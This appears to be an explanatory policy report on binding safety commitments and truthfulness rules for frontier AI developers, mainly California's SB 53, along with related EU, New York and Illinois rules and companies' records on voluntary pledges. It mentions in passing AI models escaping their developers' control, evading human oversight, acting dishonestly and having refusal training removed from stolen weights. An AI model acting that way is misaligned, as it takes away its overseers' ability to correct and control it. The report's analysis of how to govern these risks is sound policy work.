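# Mandatory public safety commitments and truthful communication rules for frontier AI companies

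## What frontier AI companies promise and say about safety

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the world's most capable AI models. Since 2023, many of them have published promises about how they will handle the gravest risks from those models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. They also regularly make claims about their existing models, including what the models can do, which tests the company ran and how well the safeguards work. At first the promises were voluntary, and no law dealt specifically with them or with the claims. The European Union and three American states began to change that in 2025 and 2026.

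### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest existing capability. Because a statute needs a measurable threshold, the American states have based theirs on the computing power used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Computing power only approximates capability, and may do so less well as training methods change. The California Department of Technology must therefore recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

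A safety framework is a company's published document explaining how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks then in existence. All twelve described safeguards for models in use, but only eight gave conditions under which the company would halt development.

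Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is fairly precise. A model reaches it when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 allowed.

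An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, a stated safeguard will be in place, or work will pause. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example that if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, the company must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. A longer version adds that the company must store the model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights may be able to remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Under this version, a company that cannot yet do both should neither deploy nor store such a model.

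Conditional commitments are practical because people who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who never expect them can agree to the same commitment, which requires little until the condition is met. But it is hard to know when the condition has been met. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would be to give novices a model and see whether they produce a weapon. As the Carnegie Endowment piece explains, developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology, and some build in a buffer so that safeguards are due before the model reaches the threshold.

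The last of the basic documents is the system card, or model card, which a company publishes with a model to describe the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. A company writes one framework and revises it from time to time, but it writes a new system card for each major model. Frameworks therefore consist largely of promises, while system cards consist largely of claims about what the company has already done and found.

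### From voluntary pledges to statutes

The first joint pledges came on July 21, 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the companies pledged to test their models for dangers to cybersecurity and biosecurity, protect model weights, share safety findings with one another and publish more about what their models could and could not do. The testing was to include red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The companies also pledged to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures publicly, according to the text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Ee and O'Brien noted that the announcement did not explain how a bad red-teaming result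 would affect the decision to release a model.

If-then commitments were an attempt to supply that link. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework based on it on September 19 of that year. The policy sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below, and Anthropic committed to pausing deployment and development as needed to keep to them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) had gone through eight versions by May 26, 2026, including a complete rewrite that February. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon produced their own frameworks. DeepMind's first one was looser because it listed thresholds and safeguards but let the company decide case by case which safeguard went with which threshold.

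The idea spread well beyond these three companies in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen included most of the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu.ai of China, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

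The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is quite specific about what those frameworks should contain. A company must:

- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable unless the company mitigates it, and explain how it chose them;
- describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds, including through security for unreleased model weights;
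- lay down in advance what it will do if a model reaches or passes a threshold.

The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. They agreed to assign staff and resources to these commitments and to report publicly on how they were carrying them out, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

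These promises were substantial on paper but left companies considerable discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and its approach "may evolve" provided the company explains the change publicly. The text contains no penalty and gives no outside body the power to decide whether a company has complied. Four more companies joined later, and METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management by AI companies as voluntary, but noted that a few jurisdictions had begun to legally require some of these practices.

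The European Union moved first. Its AI Act places binding obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to show that they comply. The first commitment in the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a safety framework. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's obligations, but it may demonstrate this by other suitable means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

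American states legislated directly on frameworks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, and a year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) called SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. Among the SB 1047 provisions that SB 53 left out was an annual audit by independent assessors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

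New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed it on condition of changes, which lawmakers passed a few months later, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act repeats much of California's wording. Illinois then enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which brought back the annual independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies that audit as the main difference between the Illinois act and the other two.

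| Instrument | Adoption | Position in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 10, 2025 | AI Act rules for these models apply from August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | European Commission; artificialintelligenceact.eu |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Goodwin |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 19, 2025; amendments signed March 27, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
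| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 | Levi and colleagues |

### Keeping promises and telling the truth

The state laws contain two separate duties. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how the company manages that risk, or about its compliance with its own framework. "Material" means important enough to affect the decisions of the people a statement is addressed to. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack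 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

A company can breach its duty to follow its safety framework while honouring its duty to speak truthfully about safety, or the reverse. In October 2024, before any of these laws existed, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its own policy ran out. This was a small failure to follow the framework, and Anthropic reported it truthfully. Another company could carry out every step in its framework but falsely announce that outside experts had found its new model harmless.

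The duties also apply to different companies. Under the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only large frontier developers need a framework, but every frontier developer must avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. A start-up with a very large model and hardly any revenue would therefore have to be truthful about that risk but would not need a framework. The amended New York act, as published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, makes the same distinction.

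Neither duty covers everything a company might say about its models. For example, the ban does not apply to an inflated claim about how well a model writes software if the claim has no bearing on catastrophic risk. Such claims are a matter for older consumer protection and securities laws.

### Promises, facts and forecasts

Companies make three kinds of public statements about safety, and the kind of statement affects what it would take to show that a company did wrong. SB 53 does not use these categories, but its clauses apply differently to each.

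A promise concerns the company's own future conduct. In its framework, as METR quotes it, Meta promises that if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". If Meta did not intend to keep this promise, the sentence misrepresented the company's plans. Otherwise, it was neither true nor false when Meta published it. Whether Meta keeps the promise depends on what it does when the condition arises. For a promise inside a framework, the relevant part of SB 53 is the requirement to comply with the framework.

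A statement of present or past fact is true or false when the company makes it. Anthropic's admission about the three-day delay is an example, and "we tested this model for help with biological weapons" would be another. Someone with access to the company's records could check either one. The false-statement ban applies most directly to statements of this kind.

Forecasts and opinions are harder to judge as true or false. In the same October 2024 notice, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, but said "we believe the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low". Such a belief can be wrong without anyone having lied. SB 53 exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so a sincere forecast with no reasonable basis is not exempt.

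European regulators have a particular reason to tolerate forecasts that turn out to be wrong. The Code of Practice requires signatories to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. It allows them to give a range of dates or a probability distribution, along with their assumptions and uncertainties. If a wrong date counted as a false statement, companies would have a strong incentive to make these estimates too vague to be useful.

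The wording of a sentence does not always show whether it is a promise. OpenAI states in its framework, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. The sentence is in the present tense, but it works as a promise about any model OpenAI has yet to build. In an October 2024 notice, Anthropic described safeguards that its future systems "will" have, but labelled the descriptions non-binding.

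Some of the most important statements mix fact with judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. The same announcement conceded that ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An attorney general trying to prove such a determination false would probably need more than a second expert who read the same test results differently. Evidence that the company did not believe its conclusion, or had no reasonable basis for it, would be much stronger.

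## The case for making safety commitments binding

Keeping a serious safety promise can be expensive, because a company that holds back a model until its safeguards are ready gives competitors time to release something similar and win customers. The main argument for making such promises legally binding is that every company faces this pressure, including any that would rather be careful.

### The commitment problem as a game

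Suppose two companies, A and B, have each promised to hold back dangerous models until the right safeguards are in place. Each then decides whether to keep or drop the promise. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second, in arbitrary units.

| | B keeps its promise | B drops its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops its promise** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If companies A and B both keep their safety promises, each gets a payoff of 3, because the risks stay low and neither falls behind. If only A drops its promise, A takes the lead and gets 4, while B falls behind and gets 1. If both drop their promises, each gets 2, because the risks are higher and neither gains a lead.

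A does better by dropping its promise, whatever B does. If B keeps its promise, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping it. If B drops its promise, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping it. B faces the same choice, so both drop their promises and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The policy writer Peter Wildeford applied the idea to AI companies in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), arguing that those that ignore safety can move faster and spend less, which pushes the others to do the same.

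If a company faces an expected penalty of 1.5 for dropping its promise, keeping the promise becomes the better choice whatever its rival does. When the rival keeps its promise, dropping is worth 2.5, compared with 3 for keeping. When the rival drops its promise, the values are 0.5 and 1. Any expected penalty above 1 reverses the choice for both companies. Both then keep their promises, avoid the penalty, and end up with 3 each instead of 2, so a company could sensibly support a law that restricts it.

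To deter a company from breaking a commitment, the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, must exceed what the company gains from the breach. If the authorities catch and punish one breach in four, the penalty must be more than four times that gain. The gain alone could be far more than the $1 million maximum that SB 53 sets for a violation.

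The result also depends on three assumptions. First, the law must cover every important rival. If it doesn't cover B, B will still drop its promise, and A, which must now keep its own, gets 1 instead of 2. Second, someone must be able to detect breaches. Otherwise the expected penalty is zero, however large the fine. Third, the promised safeguards must reduce risk enough to be worth keeping. If they don't, two companies that keep their promises don't get 3 each, and the law may only add costs.

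Companies might also solve the problem without a law. They release new models every few months, so each can threaten to abandon its own promise for good if the other breaks its word. A company that drops its promise would then gain 1 in the current round and lose 1 in every later round. With these payoffs, the threat works if each round matters to the companies at least half as much as the one before. But they must be able to see each other's breaches, and the threat becomes harder to sustain as more companies join the race. To judge whether voluntary promises are enough, we therefore also need evidence of how companies have treated them.

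### The record on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Eight companies joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: security practices for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

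A company earned one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest. The team counted only information available by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

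| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and marking the origin of content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

Many companies scored full marks on watermarking because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Weight security is the weakest area on either of the two averages the paper gives for it, 17% and 23%. The averages apparently differ because the paper lists Palantir's score as both 0% and 100%.

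A zero may mean that a company did the work without disclosing it, since only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The scores therefore don't show that the companies broke about half their promises. Secrecy is especially reasonable for weight security, since a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. In other respects the scoring was generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that had the opposite effect. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

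The results only partly fit the two-company game. If the game fully explained them, the companies competing hardest at the frontier would have done worst, but the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. One likely reason is that many of the promises required little sacrifice. For instance, all sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they also do to sell them.

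The study better supports the narrower case for requiring disclosure. Nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed, researchers searching hundreds of documents could not confirm almost half of what the signatories had promised. The study is weaker evidence on whether penalties would improve conduct, and Wang and colleagues noted that little evidence was available to compare voluntary and mandatory approaches because most of the policies were so new.

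### Missed deadlines after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the promised safety frameworks were due when the Paris summit opened in February 2025. The March 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with frameworks and eight signatories without one. Six of the eight had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

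The number was still eight of twenty in November, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies' safety practices, still listed Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) as signatories with no published framework.

xAI met the Paris deadline with a draft. xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025) applied only to "future models not currently in development", which left out everything the company already had. It also promised an updated version within three months. That deadline passed on May 10 without one, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from the findings of a watchdog group, The Midas Project. In July the company released its new model, Grok 4, without a system card, according to Nolan (2025),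 in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The finished document, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated August 20, six months after the Paris summit.

Even then, xAI promised little. It proposed to judge the risk that a model might pursue its own goals by checking that the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the test has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic form of that risk. According to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, xAI soon broke the new policy when it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1.

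xAI was more punctual when the deadline was a legal one. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated December 30, 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and states that it complies with the law. This is one company and one deadline, and xAI already had a framework to revise, but supporters of binding rules would expect this kind of change.

Google's case was less clear-cut. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public for free but published nothing about safety testing. The campaign group PauseAI describes what followed in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. In early April, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental". Google published a card on April 16 that did not mention outside testing, then added a reference to external testers on April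 28 without naming them. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought the missing card also broke the company's 2023 promise to the US government.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, also reported the company's reply that it was honouring its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

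Part of the accusation is convincing. In the Seoul text, companies agreed to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders help assess their models, and Google had not done so for months. The complaint about the late model card is harder to judge because the commitments, as reproduced by AGORA, set no deadline for publishing test results and do not define "deploying" a model. Google could therefore argue that an experimental release did not count. In their letter, the lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.

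OpenAI made a similar exception that spring when it said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". In both cases, the company that made the promise also decided when it applied. Such disputes would still arise under a legal duty, but a regulator or a court could settle them.

### Planning around a promise, and reaching companies that make none

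A reliable promise helps people outside the company plan, but they cannot plan around one that the company is free to drop. A government preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks needs some idea of whether developers will release a model that makes such attacks easy. A business that builds products on a developer's model wants to know when the developer might withdraw it.

Vague promises also make it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic's the highest at 34% and Cohere's the lowest at 8%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate"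 for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and did not make clear who had the final say.

The benchmark was demanding for such a young industry, and its scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Legal force would create consequences for breaking clear commitments and give officials grounds to ask a company what it did when a model reached a threshold, though it would not make vague commitments clearer.

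Binding rules can also cover companies that would not volunteer, because a statute can apply to any developer that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, and Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

Wider coverage matters because companies often make their caution depend on what others do. AI Lab Watch, which tracks the safety practices of AI companies, recommends conditional promises for measures that would be costly and ineffective if one company acted alone. Each company would commit to act if assured that all the other frontier developers would do the same, and would explain what assurance it needed. In the game, this protects A from ending up with a payoff of 1.

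Somebody has to assure each company that its competitors will pause too. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause by mid-2026, and some of them cited what competitors might do. Anthropic, for example, dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Several of these companies had endorsed the option of a joint slowdown, but none had agreed to go first. Their condition was that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms.

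A law could supply that assurance among the companies it covers. It would provide much less assurance about a foreign competitor beyond the courts' reach, so a company that most fears such a competitor would still have a reason to resist the law. The game supports that reason, because a rule that applies to A but not to B leaves A worse off than no rule.

### Voluntary promises as a stage towards regulation

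Some supporters of strong safety rules see value in starting with voluntary ones. Wildeford points to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before regulators made many of them law. Trying a practice voluntarily shows whether it works and what it costs. Legislators who skip this stage may create something like American environmental review, which Wildeford says has delayed clean energy projects for years.

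Voluntary promises may also have legal effects before any new statute passes. In a negligence suit, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care and often looks at what similar companies do. If most frontier developers test their models for help with biological weapons, a company that skips the tests and causes harm will find its conduct harder to defend.

People disagree about how much breaking a promise harms a company while safety commitments remain voluntary. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* (2024) argued that companies can violate voluntary commitments "without serious repercussions" and called for binding law. One reader replied that this was too simple. A company that breaks a commitment looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own staff, and it may face claims that it misled customers or shareholders. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle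 teams and procedures once they exist.

These points explain why companies keep many of their promises. They are a weaker argument for waiting, and Wildeford accepts much of the case against waiting. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI systems can go from guessing to outperforming people on some tasks in two or three years. Other industries have also learned from disasters. A dam collapse in Pennsylvania in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Learning from disasters is much less acceptable if a single failure could affect billions of people.

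Negligence law has a similar weakness, since a claim normally comes after somebody has suffered harm. Courts also judge negligence partly by what is normal in the industry, so if the leading developers relax their practices together, a court may find nothing unusual in any one developer's conduct.

Companies had been writing voluntary safety frameworks for about two years when California made them compulsory for the largest developers. Wildeford recommends roughly this sequence, so the argument for starting with voluntary promises is no longer a strong objection to laws like California's, which require companies to publish a framework and follow it. It is a stronger objection to detailed technical requirements that no company has yet tried.

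### The risk of fixing poor practices in place

A rule can also come too early. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. If the median framework earns 18% of the available marks, a law that made today's frameworks binding as written would preserve many bad ones. Such a law would have required xAI to meet its honesty threshold from August 2025, whether or not doing so made anyone safer.

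Supporters usually reply that a duty to publish commitments and follow them still lets companies decide what the commitments contain. A company can replace a poor test with a better one, as long as it publishes the change and follows the new version. Companies also have plenty of room to improve without waiting for new science. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

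This reply addresses the fear of frozen rules, but the same flexibility lets a company weaken its promises. Legal force may even encourage that, because a company that knows it will be penalized for breaking a precise promise has a reason to make a vague one, or none. Legislators can respond by specifying what a framework must cover, but the more they specify, the more they risk locking in the wrong practice.

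### Whether a regulator must be able to block releases

Others argue that making companies follow their own promises is far too weak. A developer that writes its own framework can promise very little and comply perfectly. In the game, a company loses nothing by keeping such a promise, so a penalty for dropping it doesn't change the company's behavior. A company could release a model that its own safety staff considered dangerous, as long as its framework allowed it.

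Critics who take this view want an outside body to set a safety standard, independent auditors to test each new frontier model against it, and a regulator that can block the release of any model that fails. One of their reasons is that a fine comes only after a breach, and is of little use if the breach has helped someone start an epidemic.

The published frameworks are good evidence for making safety commitments binding. In 2026, after xAI had issued the framework it described as complying with SB 53, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. OpenAI's leaders could override its internal safety advisory group. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure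 them, which makes their promises hard for an official to enforce.

But a regulator that can block a release needs a standard for deciding when to do it, and industry practice is least developed in this area. A company that combined the best available practices would score 75% on governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. A licensing body set up now would have to develop the standard itself, and could block harmless models or approve dangerous ones while it learned. Supporters answer that regulators of aircraft and medicines also began with immature science, and that companies produced better evidence once they needed it to get approval.

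The US government has shown that it does not need a licensing system to stop a model. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, using an export-control directive that cited national security. An emergency order may prevent harm, but other developers learn little from it about what safety evidence they should prepare for their own models.

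The critics are right that promises companies write for themselves cannot guarantee adequate safety, even when the law enforces them. But requiring companies to publish and follow a safety framework can still help before anyone agrees on a licensing standard. A regulator deciding whether to block a model would need to know what the company tested, what it found and which safeguards it had in place, and the requirement can start producing that information.

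A check at release would also miss some of the risk. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A power to block public release would not have prevented that use. SB 53 requires a framework that covers internal use as well.

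## How a duty to publish and follow a safety framework works

California's SB 53 makes a company's safety promises binding but lets the company decide what to promise. The enacted text, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. New York and Illinois have since adopted almost the same sentence.

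### Who needs a framework

Only large frontier developers, those that pass both the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the $500 million revenue test, need a framework. Operations that a company intends to use count towards the computing threshold, so the law applies before a training run passes it.

The revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a start-up that first passes $500 million in 2026 will need a framework from January 2027. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a rich parent company can't avoid the duty by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no revenue.

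Any such line will be wrong for some models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a definition that is too broad imposes needless rules on fairly harmless models, while one that is too narrow leaves out dangerous ones. California's lawmakers chose to risk making theirs too narrow. They raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns and dropped models below the computing threshold from the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 2025). In the act's findings, they concede that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

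Only the legislature can change which developers the act covers. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general do so by regulation, but the final act only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes. In its recommendations, the department must favor definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can check. The current definition is hard for outsiders to check because they can usually only estimate how much computing power went into a model.

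### What the framework must cover

The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and testing models against them;
3. applying safeguards in light of the test results;
4. reviewing those results and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
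5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need a new public report;
7. securing unreleased model weights against theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, a defined class of serious events;
9. governing the company so that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

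Items 2 and 3 together have the outline of an if-then commitment, with a threshold and a safeguard that depends on it. But the act doesn't say where to set the threshold or how strong the safeguard must be, and the list doesn't include a promise to pause development. This omission matters because a third of the frameworks METR compared in 2025 gave no conditions for halting development.

The committee analysis describes the bill as "very light-touch" and explains that developers need only say "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could satisfy item 5 of the list by writing that it brings in outside testers when it sees a need, but a framework that left out the subject would be deficient.

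### The duty to follow it

The words "comply with" make the framework legally binding. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", even if no one has been hurt.

Under SB 53, a company breaks the law when it doesn't follow its own published safety framework, so the same conduct can be legal at one company and illegal at another. Suppose two companies each release a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The company that had promised to run this test before every release has broken the law. The other, which had promised to run it "where appropriate", can argue that it judged the test inappropriate this time, although its model may be just as dangerous.

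The duty to "implement" the framework probably adds something to the duty to comply with it. Many promises apply only once a model crosses a threshold, so a company could go for years without being able to break them. If the company published a procedure for when a model crosses the threshold but never appointed anyone to run it, it would in a sense have complied with the promise but failed to implement the procedure.

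SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, so the duty to follow one does not make everything in a company's safety policy binding. For example, a promise in the same document to reduce political bias is unlikely to be enforceable under the act.

### Annual reviews and changes

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It may conclude that no update is necessary. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

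The company can change its framework without permission or advance notice. The 30-day limit most naturally means that a new version can be in use for up to a month before the public sees it. The act also sets no standard for the justification, so "we no longer think this test is informative" would count, and so would "our competitors have stopped doing this". But the requirement does guarantee a dated public record of what changed and the company's stated reason, which outsiders can compare with the old version.

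### A report with each new model

The framework covers all of a company's frontier models. SB 53 also requires a transparency report on each new model, or substantially modified version of an existing one, no later than the day the company deploys it.

A smaller frontier developer's report only has to cover basic information, not the model's dangers. It must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part and what else it did to fulfill its framework for that model. A system card that contains the required information is enough, so companies that already publish good ones have little to add.

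These provisions would settle some of the arguments that arose under the voluntary commitments. Google could defend its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release "experimental". Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, whatever it calls the release. The law makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a company might try to claim that exception for a public preview. That would be difficult if millions of people were using the preview for ordinary work.

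OpenAI said it did not publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". That reason would now also have to meet a legal definition. A company that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model cannot decide for itself that the result is not a frontier model. It still has some discretion over updates, because it sets out in its own framework how it determines when a modified model needs a new report.

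A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. The final act keeps the summaries confidential and exempts them from the state's public records law.

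### What a company may black out

Safety documents can contain information that would help an attacker or a competitor. A company may therefore redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full text for five years.

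The trade-secret ground for redaction is the easiest to abuse, since a company could regard nearly any detail of its testing as commercially valuable. SB 53 allows only "necessary" redactions, but nobody checks them in advance, and the company doesn't have to send the full version to a state agency. The requirement to keep the unredacted information for five years mainly preserves evidence for a later investigation.

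### Why California left the content to the companies

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts to propose another approach. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its principles on "trust but verify". It took no position on particular bills, but the Assembly committee described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations.

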